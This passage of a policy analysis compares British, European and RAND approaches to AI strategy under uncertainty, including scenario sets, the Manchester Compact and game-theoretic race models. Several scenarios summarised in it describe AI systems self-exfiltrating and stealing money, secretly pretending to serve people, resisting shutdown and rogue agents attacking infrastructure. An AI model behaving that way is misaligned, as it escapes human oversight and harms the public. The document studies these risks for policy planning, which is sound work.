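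*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, criticises the race framing behind such plans. It argues that the arms-race metaphor makes policy for middle powers look like a choice between the American and Chinese sides, when these countries' security depends more on finding a secure place in global supply chains. It accuses Britain of "policy incoherence" for choosing to grow domestic AI companies while easing competition enforcement against the dominant technology firms. If that is right, some of the return on British investment will go to the foreign companies whose power the plan was meant to balance.

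### If the worst outcome is loss of control

Clifford's asymmetry depends on the worst result of "too much" investment. Some idle data centres and a few failed companies would be a limited loss, but the loss from an AI system that nobody can control may have no limit, and the argument would need to account for that.

Let *G* be the bet's net economic gain, *L* the cost to Britain of losing control of AI, and *d* the amount by which the bet raises the chance of that loss. The bet is worth making if

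*G* > *d* × *L*

Suppose, using invented figures, that *G* is £100 billion and *L* is £50 trillion. The bet then fails if it raises the chance of losing control by more than 0.2 percentage points. If it lowers that chance, *d* is negative and the case for investing is stronger than Clifford made it.

Nobody knows *d*, and it probably differs across parts of the plan. Testing frontier models should lower it. A new frontier company would add a competitor, and in Take-Off people dismiss warnings about the leading system because they are in an arms race. Rapid adoption may not make loss of control more likely, but it could make it more harmful, since the system in Take-Off does its damage through critical services that people have handed over to it.

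Clifford's best reply is that staying out would not protect Britain, because the dangerous system in Take-Off is American and British restraint would not have stopped anyone from building it. Clifford wants a stake partly to influence AI's "values, safety and governance". The reply works if owning part of a frontier company gives a government influence and the government uses it to encourage caution. But ministers who have invested public money in a company's growth also have a reason not to slow it down. The asymmetry still holds for testing, skills and research. For national champions, it is unclear whether the bet makes the worst outcome more or less likely.

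GO-Science asks policymakers to consider whether their own proposals make a particular scenario more likely. Clifford does not ask whether the national bet on AI would do so. His plan also does not name any event that would end the bet, though he expects the Sovereign AI Unit to refine its strategy as the technology matures.

### Delivery, and pressure for a law

A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report listed 38 of the 50 actions as met. Ministers had named five Growth Zones, which they credited with £28.2 billion of investment, and opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. The plan's 2026 infographic shows that national AI computing capacity rose about tenfold between 2024 and 2025. The target for 2030 is another twentyfold increase. The Sovereign AI Unit had started more modestly, by funding a collection of data for drug discovery,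 and at that scale it looks more like a hedge than an attempt to build a rival to OpenAI.

Feng Li of Bayes Business School doubts that completed actions are the right measure. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Li writes, "If success were measured by activity, Britain would be leading the world." The number of completed actions also doesn't show whether the bet on AI was a good one, because ministers would have completed the same 38 whether AI progress had stalled or accelerated.

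On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill to address human rights risks and a single regulator able to enforce it (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Its 20 recommendations would place duties on companies that develop AI as well as those that use it. The government had two months to respond, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

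In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made an economic case for safety rules. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but warns that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. The MPs found ten gaps in British safety policy. For example, the AI Security Institute relies on companies' goodwill for access to new models, companies have no duty to report incidents, and the state has no power to halt a release. If the MPs are right about trust, safety rules would help to deliver the return that Clifford promised. They also think Britain could sell AI testing to the world, which would give it influence over the technology without a frontier company of its own.

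### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement on a single principle, that people must always keep control of AI. He wants leaders to adopt it as the "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
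- Developers report incidents quickly and tell governments and the public about the risks.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute (2026) had written to Burnham the day before. Its leaders told him there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build their successors without human control.

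Burnham made his proposal without withdrawing any of Clifford's measures. He gave the new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, the job of unlocking AI's opportunities as well as managing it safely. The latest Budget shifted the balance of spending somewhat by adding £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That equals the most that the Sovereign AI Unit can spend.

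The compact and the bet partly support each other. Clifford wanted Britain to have a say in how AI develops, and a treaty is another way to get that say. If the treaty worked, the result might resemble the Augmented Growth scenario, where allies share safety standards and AI is mostly secure. But even in that scenario, GO-Science expects only partial compliance, and countries suspect one another of cheating.

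Burnham's warning undercuts Clifford's fourth premise. A government that believes control could soon fail can no longer treat wasted money as the main risk of going too far, and it has reason to examine the search for frontier champions separately from the rest of the plan. Burnham did not do so in his announcement. The only bill his office mentioned, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, covers essential services and data centres, not the development of frontier models. His guardrails therefore depend for now on companies' cooperation and on agreement in the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

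## A European attempt to find policies that work in every future

In Britain, government scientists wrote the scenarios and Clifford separately wrote the plan. CFG did both jobs for the European Union. In 2025 it described five futures for AI, and the following year, in *AI Preparedness*, it looked for policies that would help Europe in all of them. *AI Preparedness* describes a "strategic trap" in which a government that bets on one future will be unprepared for the others, and a government that waits may lose its chance to act.

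Six of the twenty measures they chose are meant to make Europe more competitive. They may have chosen these six because competitiveness helps in every future, or for some other reason.

### Five futures

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, tell each future as a year-by-year story with two possible endings.

| Scenario | What happens | How it might end |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Developers run short of good training data, AI agents stay unreliable and investment dries up | AI becomes a cheap everyday tool, or criminals use open models for a wave of hacking |
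| Big AI | Agents transform office work, and a few American companies control them | Digital workers drive growth at the expense of human ones, or the companies become too strong for governments to challenge |
| Arms Race | The United States and China each run a secret state project with their leading AI companies | War over Taiwan, or an uneasy truce that Europe helps to monitor |
| Diplomacy | A commercial model copies itself to outside servers and steals about $140,000, and alarmed governments negotiate | A licensing treaty, or a pause that gives way to renewed competition |
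| Takeoff | AI takes over AI research, and rivalry pushes safety work aside | Material abundance, or AI systems that only pretended to serve people |

The Centre for Future Generations says in a note on its method that its team began with nine yes-or-no questions. One asks whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, and another whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to outpace each other. The questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the stories with 20 outside experts, none with direct ties to the industry. The team considered giving each future a probability but decided against it.

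These futures are more varied than the British ones, which all contain some form of race. In Plateau, talk of an arms race fades once analysts conclude that AI will not give anyone a decisive military edge. But the team ruled out an arms race without automated AI research as "unrealistic", arguing that governments would not treat AI as a security priority unless AI was speeding up its own development. That excludes an important case, in which two countries race hard for an advantage that never comes. Arbel and Tokson's spiral of mutual suspicion could produce such a race, and the money spent on keeping up would achieve very little.

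### From forty measures to twenty

CFG chose its measures in five steps:

1. The team drew up a longlist of more than forty, mainly from its scenario work and from a companion paper on Europe and AGI.
2. Seven members of staff independently scored each measure from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability (how feasible it is, given current institutions and political appetite) and practical difficulty.
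3. They noted the scenarios in which the measure would be especially valuable, and any in which it could backfire.
4. Each of them recorded an overall level of confidence in the measure and voted for a personal top ten.
5. The team kept twenty measures that did well across the scenarios, with extra weight for high confidence and top-ten votes.

It then sorted the twenty into three groups. The six BUILD measures include unified capital markets, special zones for data centres and hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. The seven DEFEND measures cover threats and dependencies, and include AI-powered cyber defence and European leverage over chip-making. The seven LEAD measures concern global governance, and include safety research, verification tools and a "CERN for AI", a shared research institute modelled on the European physics laboratory.

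CFG states that it relied on expert judgement, not quantitative modelling. RAND's analysts tested the terrorism insurance law by running a computer model thousands of times, whereas CFG had seven colleagues read five scenarios and give their opinions. They put no number on robustness, and the report does not define the words it uses as ratings, such as "critical", "essential" and "important". The evaluators may also have shared many assumptions, since four of the report's six listed authors had already helped to write the scenarios or the companion paper.

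The team declined to say which future was most likely, but each evaluator's guess could still influence the list through the confidence scores and top-ten votes. For example, an evaluator who privately expects an arms race will probably feel most confident about measures that help in one.

The team flagged a measure as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which future arrived. Flagged measures were not automatically rejected. Keeping one is reasonable if it has a manageable side effect, but a measure whose value depends heavily on the future is not robust. CFG does not say which of the twenty measures were flagged, and in its twenty notes on robustness it never names a scenario in which a measure would do harm. It gives some warnings elsewhere, for example that investing too much in computing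 could bring poor returns, but it doesn't connect this one to a scenario.

### Three measures in five futures

European companies raise money under 27 sets of national rules. CFG wants the EU to harmonise its insolvency laws, financial supervision and market rules so that savings can cross borders, and to let pension funds invest more in young companies. It reports that EU pension funds put 0.018 per cent of their assets into venture capital, compared with 1.9 per cent in the United States, and that European firms received 6 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in 2023.

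Foundational safety science means public funding for research into how models work inside, how to make them pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to build safeguards that survive tampering. Verification infrastructure means tools for checking where developers train and run their models, and for what purpose, without exposing their secrets. CFG rates the three measures as follows:

| Scenario | Unified capital markets | Safety science | Verification |
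|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Valuable, but less urgent | Valuable, but less urgent | Less in demand |
| Big AI | Critical | Important | Moderate value |
| Arms Race | Critical | Critical | Essential |
| Diplomacy | Important | Highly valuable | Essential |
| Takeoff | Essential | Essential | Important |

By these ratings, capital markets and safety science are about equally robust. The stories behind the ratings suggest otherwise.

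In Big AI, American companies keep newcomers out because they control chips, cloud services, data and distribution as well as capital. Özcan and colleagues write that the barrier is "not just about money", but capital markets reform would supply only money. In Arms Race, governments finance the leading projects and chips are the scarce resource, so European investors with more capital would still have to wait for chips. Europe gains influence in that scenario mainly through monitoring, after it helps to place independent auditors in American and Chinese data centres.

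Takeoff is harder to judge, because CFG rated each measure once per scenario and this scenario has two very different endings. Being able to raise money quickly would help Europe adapt to abundance, but it wouldn't help if Europe's AI systems were secretly working against it, and the money might pay for more of those systems. CFG also warns that capacity must be in place before a takeoff begins, yet it gives this reform its lowest rating for tractability and its highest for difficulty.

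The reform's great strength is that most of its benefits do not depend on AI. If AI stalled, a European battery maker or drug company would still find it easier to raise money. The main risk in Plateau is that pension funds might buy into AI start-ups shortly before the crash that Özcan and colleagues describe.

Safety science has a clearer use in each scenario. In Arms Race, competing governments and companies neglect it, so public money may be the only funding available. In one ending of Diplomacy, researchers learn to detect when a model is deceiving them, and a treaty follows. Even in Plateau, the wave of hacking begins when outsiders strip the safeguards from an open model, which tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent. CFG rates the measure as highly tractable and easy to implement. That is true of awarding grants, but CFG acknowledges that tamper-resistant training remains technically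 unproven.

### Where competitiveness enters

The team counted a measure as robust if it contributed to "Europe's position across multiple AI futures". That is an understandable goal for people advising Europe, but it builds a competitive standard into the test. A measure that improved Europe's standing could pass even if it made the world slightly more dangerous, while one that made everyone safer but somewhat weakened Europe's standing would have trouble passing.

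The longlist leaned the same way. Many of its candidates came from a companion paper, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which defined preparedness partly as "competitive positioning and leverage". Many of the economic proposals had already appeared in a 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. CFG acknowledges that Europe's fragmented markets and slow permits "are not new problems" and argues that AI makes them more costly. That may well be right, but almost any sensible growth policy would pass CFG's test, because Europe would want to be richer in all five futures.

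Political tractability may have narrowed the list further. CFG says that it prefers tractable measures to politically challenging ones, and that the list may omit options facing prohibitive barriers. It still kept three measures with the lowest tractability rating: unifying capital markets, protecting tax revenue against automation, and reducing dependence on foreign energy and materials. All three are in BUILD or DEFEND, and no measure in LEAD has that rating. None of the twenty measures would stop a company from building a more dangerous model. CFG suggests considering a higher computing threshold for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI as models grow.

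Economic measures seem to have needed only to be important to make the list, while safety measures also had to be easy. The evidence is suggestive at best, because CFG does not name the measures it dropped. An innocent explanation is also possible, since Europe cannot impose a worldwide limit by itself and its AI Act already places duties on developers. Still, Negele and colleagues had asked whether Europe should "advocate a global pause beyond defined risk thresholds", so the people drawing up the list knew of the idea.

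### A measure that helps in every future can still do harm

CFG writes that today's policy choices "will shape which futures become possible". But the evaluators asked how each measure would perform if an arms race happened, and did not score whether the measure would make one more likely.

A measure can therefore pass in every scenario and still be a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Diplomacy is worth 10 points to Europe and Arms Race is worth 2, and that a measure adds one point in either. If the two futures are equally likely, Europe can expect 6 points without the measure and 7 with it. Now suppose the measure also alarms other powers and raises the chance of an arms race from 50 to 70 per cent. The expected result is

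0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.4

Europe would have done better not to adopt the measure. In this example, it stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of an arms race by more than 12.5 percentage points.

CFG could reply that Europe has little power to change the odds of a race between Washington and Beijing. That seems right for capital markets, but it is less convincing for measures designed to influence great powers, such as the plan to prepare graded restrictions on European chip-making technology. For these measures, CFG discusses how to avoid provoking escalation or retaliation but does not score that risk.

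Because of this omission, CFG also undervalues the measures that could prevent a race. In the Arms Race story, China proposes a pause on military AI and the United States refuses because nobody could check that China was complying. With working verification tools, the two governments might have reached an outcome like the one in the Diplomacy story. CFG itself argues that trusted monitoring "prevents mutual defection", yet it rates verification as "urgent", below capital markets, which it rates as "very urgent".

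### The case for building capacity first

The paper's best defence is that Europe needs capacity for safety and diplomacy as well as for competition. It argues that Europe cannot pay for secure infrastructure without economic strength, and that Europe's claims to lead on governance "ring hollow" without some independence.

The argument is most convincing for expertise. Governments that don't understand frontier AI cannot judge a company's safety claims or check compliance with a treaty. CFG describes a Dutch advisory council that spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI that never mentions large language models. Britain, by contrast, recruited former OpenAI and DeepMind staff to its AI institute within months.

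The scenarios also contain an argument for computing power. In Diplomacy, the European Commission sets aside 35 per cent of the capacity of its new AI "Gigafactories" for safety and security research, and leading companies respond by agreeing to share their alignment techniques. This fictional episode illustrates the argument but is not evidence that companies would really respond that way.

In the truce that ends one version of Arms Race, the EU helps to monitor the two superpowers, then asks for advanced AI of its own because it can hardly monitor what it does not understand. The United States and China agree, on condition that they jointly oversee Europe's supply chains. The EU, which began as a monitor, thus becomes a third bloc in what Özcan and colleagues call a "three-way balance of power".

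The defence is weakest for private capital. Investors put money where they expect a return, and nothing in the capital markets proposal directs any of it towards safety. CFG partly answers this by insisting that governments adopt the measures together, because partial implementation "doesn't deliver partial results". But the evaluators scored the measures one at a time, and the authors concede that their method does not capture how one measure affects another. A government that built the data centres but postponed the verification tools would have the capacity without the uses meant to justify it.

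CFG also does not name an event that would lead it to drop a measure, although it promises to update the list as evidence accumulates. According to a project page on Manifund, a funding platform, the team has been building a dashboard to link the scenarios to real-world indicators, which could supply the missing signposts.

### The Draghi report as a template

Negele and colleagues had been more cautious, recommending no immediate measures. They think that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe is not ready. They ask the president of the European Commission to request an "AGI Preparedness Report" from an author with technical credibility and the highest political standing, ideally within six months.

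Their reasons fit deep uncertainty well. Spending hundreds of billions of euros on data centres and energy "could prove wasteful" if the technology changes direction, and Europe may get only a few chances to act. They also leave open several questions that race strategies treat as settled, including whether Europe needs to build frontier models at all. They ask whether decision-making should speed up once models can work alone on month-long tasks, a condition close to a signpost, and how Europe could avoid wasting money on premature preparation if AGI is slow to come.

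They chose Draghi's report as their model. They admire its political backing, independence and narrow focus, but admit that after a year the EU had fully implemented only 43 of the report's 383 recommendations, or 11.2 per cent. They value the report most for giving European institutions a shared way to discuss and measure competitiveness.

That strength may be a drawback for a report on AGI. Draghi began with a known problem and had figures for energy prices, investment and productivity. Negele and colleagues want the new report to establish "hard to dispute facts" and rest on shared assumptions, while being explicit about uncertainty. But when experts disagree about how AI will develop, an eminent author can make one set of assumptions official without making them more likely to be true. The template also assumes that Europe is behind and that the remedy must be large. Negele and colleagues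 want the report to consider investments of several hundred billion euros. The first question they set for it is how Europe can capture AGI's economic benefits while remaining sovereign, and international stability comes third.

They also make a version of Clifford's asymmetric argument. They write that preparing for fast progress "builds capacity that remains valuable even if progress slows", while preparing for slow progress leaves Europe exposed. That is true of trained officials and faster decision-making, but not of the data centres that they warn could become a waste of money.

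By the summer of 2026 one of them, Maximilian Negele, was making a bolder case. In *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed him about *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario he had written with other AI researchers. They argue that Europe could become economically and politically irrelevant unless it keeps up in frontier AI. In a response also titled *Europe 2031*, Weiler (2026) summarises their remedy as heavy investment in data centres in Europe, and objects that the argument rests on assumptions the story leaves implicit.

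Jahangir notes that within days of the scenario's publication in June, the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign users' access to its most advanced models, a step the scenario had placed in 2029. The order is good evidence that dependence on American AI is risky, but weaker evidence for the proposed remedy, because a data centre in Europe would not have kept those models available. Anthropic would still have controlled them, and the American government could still have ordered it to restrict access.

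## RAND's work on AGI: crisis exercises and a model of the race

RAND has a much longer record of planning under uncertainty than CFG. *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (Davis, 2012) reviews that record. RAND now also has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, so its publications are a good test of whether its methods carry over to AI. Its researchers handled uncertainty most carefully in their crisis exercises and in a 2026 simulation of economic competition. They were less careful in a mathematical model of the race, although they did not use it to recommend racing.

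### Five problems

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on the problems that AGI could pose for American security. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented them to a Senate subcommittee the following month. He called the pace of progress towards AGI "uncertain and hotly debated", but thought the consequences serious enough to plan for. He listed five problems:

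- **Wonder weapons:** AGI suddenly gives one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate.
- **Systemic shifts:** armed forces and economies that adopt AGI well gain power over those that adopt it badly.
- **Empowered nonexperts:** AGI teaches amateurs to make dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities:** an AGI acts on its own, and in the worst case resists people who try to turn it off.
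- **Instability:** countries racing for AGI misjudge one another and start a war.

Of these, wonder weapons give a country the strongest reason to race. Mitre told the senators that in military history, adopting a technology well seems to have mattered more than inventing it first. Racing would also make instability worse. NSI (2025), a research company, reports that Mitre warned of this kind of trade-off, in which progress on one problem aggravates another.

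Mitre proposed that defence planners use the list as a "rubric" for judging their next strategy. To pass, a plan would have to cope with a loss of control and with the dangers of the race itself, which covers most of the second consistency question. But the list does not help planners weigh the problems against one another, so an official who fears wonder weapons above all can still use it to justify a race. It also leaves out the possibility that AGI does not arrive and the money spent preparing for it is wasted.

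### The day after

RAND's researchers explore these problems through "Day After AGI" exercises. Ten to sixteen players act as the president's senior national security advisers for two hours, facing a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss what to recommend, then learn that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again. Girven, who works on the series, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". By October 2025 the team had run 52 exercises on nine scenarios, and RAND now reports hundreds on its web page *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

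*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". It begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now taking over factories.

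Before they learned this, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to block Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

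The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a way to trace AI attacks quickly, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI. The term "no-regret" is slightly too strong, because isolating a data centre disrupts whoever depends on it, and the players admitted they did not know how their emergency measures would affect the economy.

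Smith and colleagues think AGI's effects are so large and so uncertain that the government is unlikely to handle them mainly through "preemptive policymaking". They expect policy to develop through crises, so they favour contingency plans and capabilities that officials can prepare in advance. This approach suits deep uncertainty because backup systems would help against all three suspects, whereas a government already committed to confronting China would have the wrong plan for two of them.

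The exercises don't test that inference. RAND's researchers already held this view and gave it as a reason for running the games. Each game also starts after the attack, when it is too late for early action, although in some runs the players discussed what might have prevented it. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread so far, which is a good argument for acting sooner. Yet nothing on the report's list of capabilities and plans would make a developer less likely to lose control of its agents.

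The players were also not very representative of a president's advisers. Seventeen of the 50 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

Another scenario, "Two Moonshots", starts with a race already under way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. The players disagreed about what to do. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing. They had all read the same briefing about China's intentions, so their disagreement came from their beliefs about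 the value of a lead and the danger of the technology.

### A model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, turn those beliefs into numbers. Two countries choose at the same moment between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and four quantities determine how well each does:

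- *A* is what AGI is worth to the country that develops it first.
- *B* is what it is worth to the other country, which adopts it later.
- *x* is the chance that a country keeping to the baseline still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half.
- *c* is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that does the same has an even chance of coming first, so it can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. If it accelerates, its chance of coming first rises to 1 − *x*, but it also bears the cost, so it can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting the first amount from the second shows that accelerating is better when

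(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is the gain from racing, which equals how much racing raises a country's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better it is to come first than second.

If the rival accelerates, the country will bear *c* whatever it does, so *c* no longer affects its choice. Accelerating raises its chance of coming first from *x* to one half, which is worth the same (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). This is positive whenever coming first is better than coming second, so racing is always the best reply to a rival that races. If the inequality above also holds, racing is best whatever the rival does.

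With the invented figures *A* = 100, *B* = 40, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 8, the gain from racing is 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than *c*. Each cell in this table lists the first country's expected payoff first.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 70, 70 | 50, 74 |
| Accelerate | 74, 50 | 62, 62 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, with both countries getting 62 instead of 70.

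Fairly small changes to the figures produce a different game:

| Change to the example | Gain from racing | Shared cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| *x* rises from 0.30 to 0.37 | 7.8 | 8 | Do what the rival does |
| *B* rises from 40 to 62 | 7.6 | 8 | Do what the rival does |
| *c* rises from 8 to 13 | 12 | 13 | Do what the rival does |
| *c* is 8 if one country races, but 25 if both do | 12 | 8 or 25 | Do the opposite of the rival |
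| *B* rises to 110, so that coming second is better | −2 | 8 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

Nobody can estimate a country's chance of winning a race to AGI to within seven percentage points. The expected loss from accelerating, *c*, is even harder to estimate, because it multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss. If each country would lose 1,000 points in a catastrophe, ten times the value of winning, then *c* exceeds 12 when accelerating raises the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.2 percentage points.

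Game theorists call a situation a coordination game when each side's best choice is to do what its rival does. The situation is then stable if both countries hold back or if both race, and the outcome depends on trust. A country should hold back if *q*, the chance that its rival holds back, is greater than the gain from racing divided by *c*. If the gain is 12 and *c* is 13, the country would have to be 92 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If *c* is 24, it would have to be only 50 per cent sure.

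Abraham and colleagues recommend ways for the two governments to verify each other's restraint. In a coordination game, verification could be enough to keep both from racing. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma it would not be enough, because a country that confirmed its rival was holding back would still do better by racing. It would need another reason to hold back, such as a penalty for breaking an agreement.

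The authors also consider a version in which the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds until AGI arrives. They call the chance that it does not arrive in a given round *p*. Each country earns *C* in every round while both hold back, and a country that races alone earns *F*. Restraint is stable if

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

In the original example, the second bracket is 12 − 8 = 4. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, holding back together must earn about 0.44 points a round more than racing alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be 4 points. People who expect AGI soon will therefore find racing more attractive, even if they agree with everyone else about the prize and the danger.

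### What the model treats as known

Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI will certainly arrive and that both countries see the same benefits and risks. But Mitre and Predd, also at RAND, call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which would make it hard for either country to tell that the game had ended. The players in Two Moonshots also disagreed sharply about benefits and risks, even though they were all on the same side.

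In the model, the two countries are also identical. Panellists at a January 2026 meeting cautioned against presenting competition with China as a simple or symmetric race (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Suppose China cares mostly about adopting AI widely, so that coming second is worth 80 to it instead of 40. Its gain from racing falls to 0.2 × 20 = 4, less than the cost of 8, so it would rather hold back if America did. But America still gains 12 from racing and races regardless, and China's best reply is then to race too. An American analyst who saw China racing might conclude that America had been right to start.

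The report describes its model as "mathematically neutral". The model doesn't favour either country, but it assumes a race by requiring exactly one country to win. The report's introduction suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration until countries find ways to coordinate. That may be true, but the algebra can't establish it without real-world values for *A*, *B*, *x* and *c*.

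The report's best defence is that it discloses nearly all of this. Its list of limitations includes differing perceptions, unequal payoffs, an advantage to coming second, and the possibility that AGI never emerges. A simple model can also help people who disagree about racing identify which number they disagree about. But RAND's terrorism insurance study explored combinations of 17 unknowns, and this model has only four in its basic form. It would therefore have been easy to map which combinations make racing the best choice, and the map would have been more useful to an official than the two cases alone.

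The results of these models depend heavily on the choice of game. A second RAND model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but in this one the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Wonder weapons and the option of striking first make matters worse, while growing risks to everyone could create conditions for cooperation.

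### Whether a lead would last

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) comes much closer to RAND's older methods by treating the value of a lead as an open question. Sytsma modelled two competing economies and tracked the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they used it and how much hardware they had. He ran thousands of simulations across wide ranges of values for the unknown quantities. In some, the follower returned to rough equality by copying and investing. In others, a modest lead grew until the follower could no longer compete.

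An intelligence explosion was only one route to lasting dominance. A leader could also pull away if wide use of its AI generated data that improved it, or if profits paid for more hardware. This is a good reply to sceptics such as Arbel and Tokson, who rest much of their case on doubts about self-improving AI.

Sytsma advises governments to watch for signs that leads are starting to compound, such as how quickly AI use spreads and how heavily countries invest in hardware. These would be useful signposts, but a follower can do most while the gap is still small, when the signs are presumably faintest, and an intelligence explosion is generally hard to counter once it has begun. Sytsma therefore recommends preparing options in advance and being ready to use them quickly. This is compatible with the contingency planning that Smith and colleagues favour, but it gives governments much less time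 to wait for evidence.

Sytsma's simulations leave out misuse, misalignment and loss of control, so he explores the benefit of leading in detail but not the shared cost. Abraham and colleagues include both but do not test a range of values for them. A government deciding whether to race would need an analysis that varies the two together.

### Whether speed is dangerous

Abraham and colleagues also review earlier research on races. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how rivalry affects safety precautions, and later authors studied rewards, sanctions, the price of computing power and what rivals know about each other. Several recommended an international body that would verify safe development and penalise countries that broke the rules.

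RAND published a broader range of views with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when countries cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, argues that competition is already making companies cut corners and that the consequences will grow as AI improves.

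If Kreps is right, accelerating could reduce some of the dangers included in *c*. Abraham and colleagues call a negative *c* implausible, so the two RAND publications disagree about whether a basic assumption of the model could be wrong. The joint volume's editors think the answer may depend on whether competition makes countries less open. The limited evidence favours Brundage. OpenAI, for example, kept quiet about the methods behind o1.

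Two other contributors examine what a country would gain by reaching AGI first. James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival, since nobody could test a disarming first strike in advance and the defender could use decoys and hide its weapons. If he is right, reaching AGI first is worth less than advocates of racing suppose. Karl Mueller in effect replies that what governments believe about AGI matters more than what it can do, because a government that wrongly expects AGI to let its rival strike safely may attack to prevent it.

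Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that trust is hard to build because military and civilian AI often work identically, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's secrets to tell them apart. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry visible marks, such as distinct hardware. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. The cartel might work without the goodwill a universal treaty would need, but the rivals would have to agree on the marks and believe that nobody was hiding unmarked military systems.

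### Strategies without a winner

Some of the centre's researchers have moved further from race framing. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that for humanity to benefit from AI, people must keep meaningful agency while living alongside it, and the world needs a security system stable enough to give them time to arrange this. One country can succeed at either without another losing.

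Yuan (2026), a research assistant at Fudan University in Shanghai, introduced a Chinese version of the paper and highlighted its claim that both countries share an interest in avoiding futures in which their "capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". A translation by a university centre reveals little about the Chinese government's views, but it does suggest that Chinese researchers find this language easier to work with than talk of American dominance. The two countries may also agree on less than the claim implies, since an American who favours racing could accept it and argue that winning is the surest way to keep America's options open.

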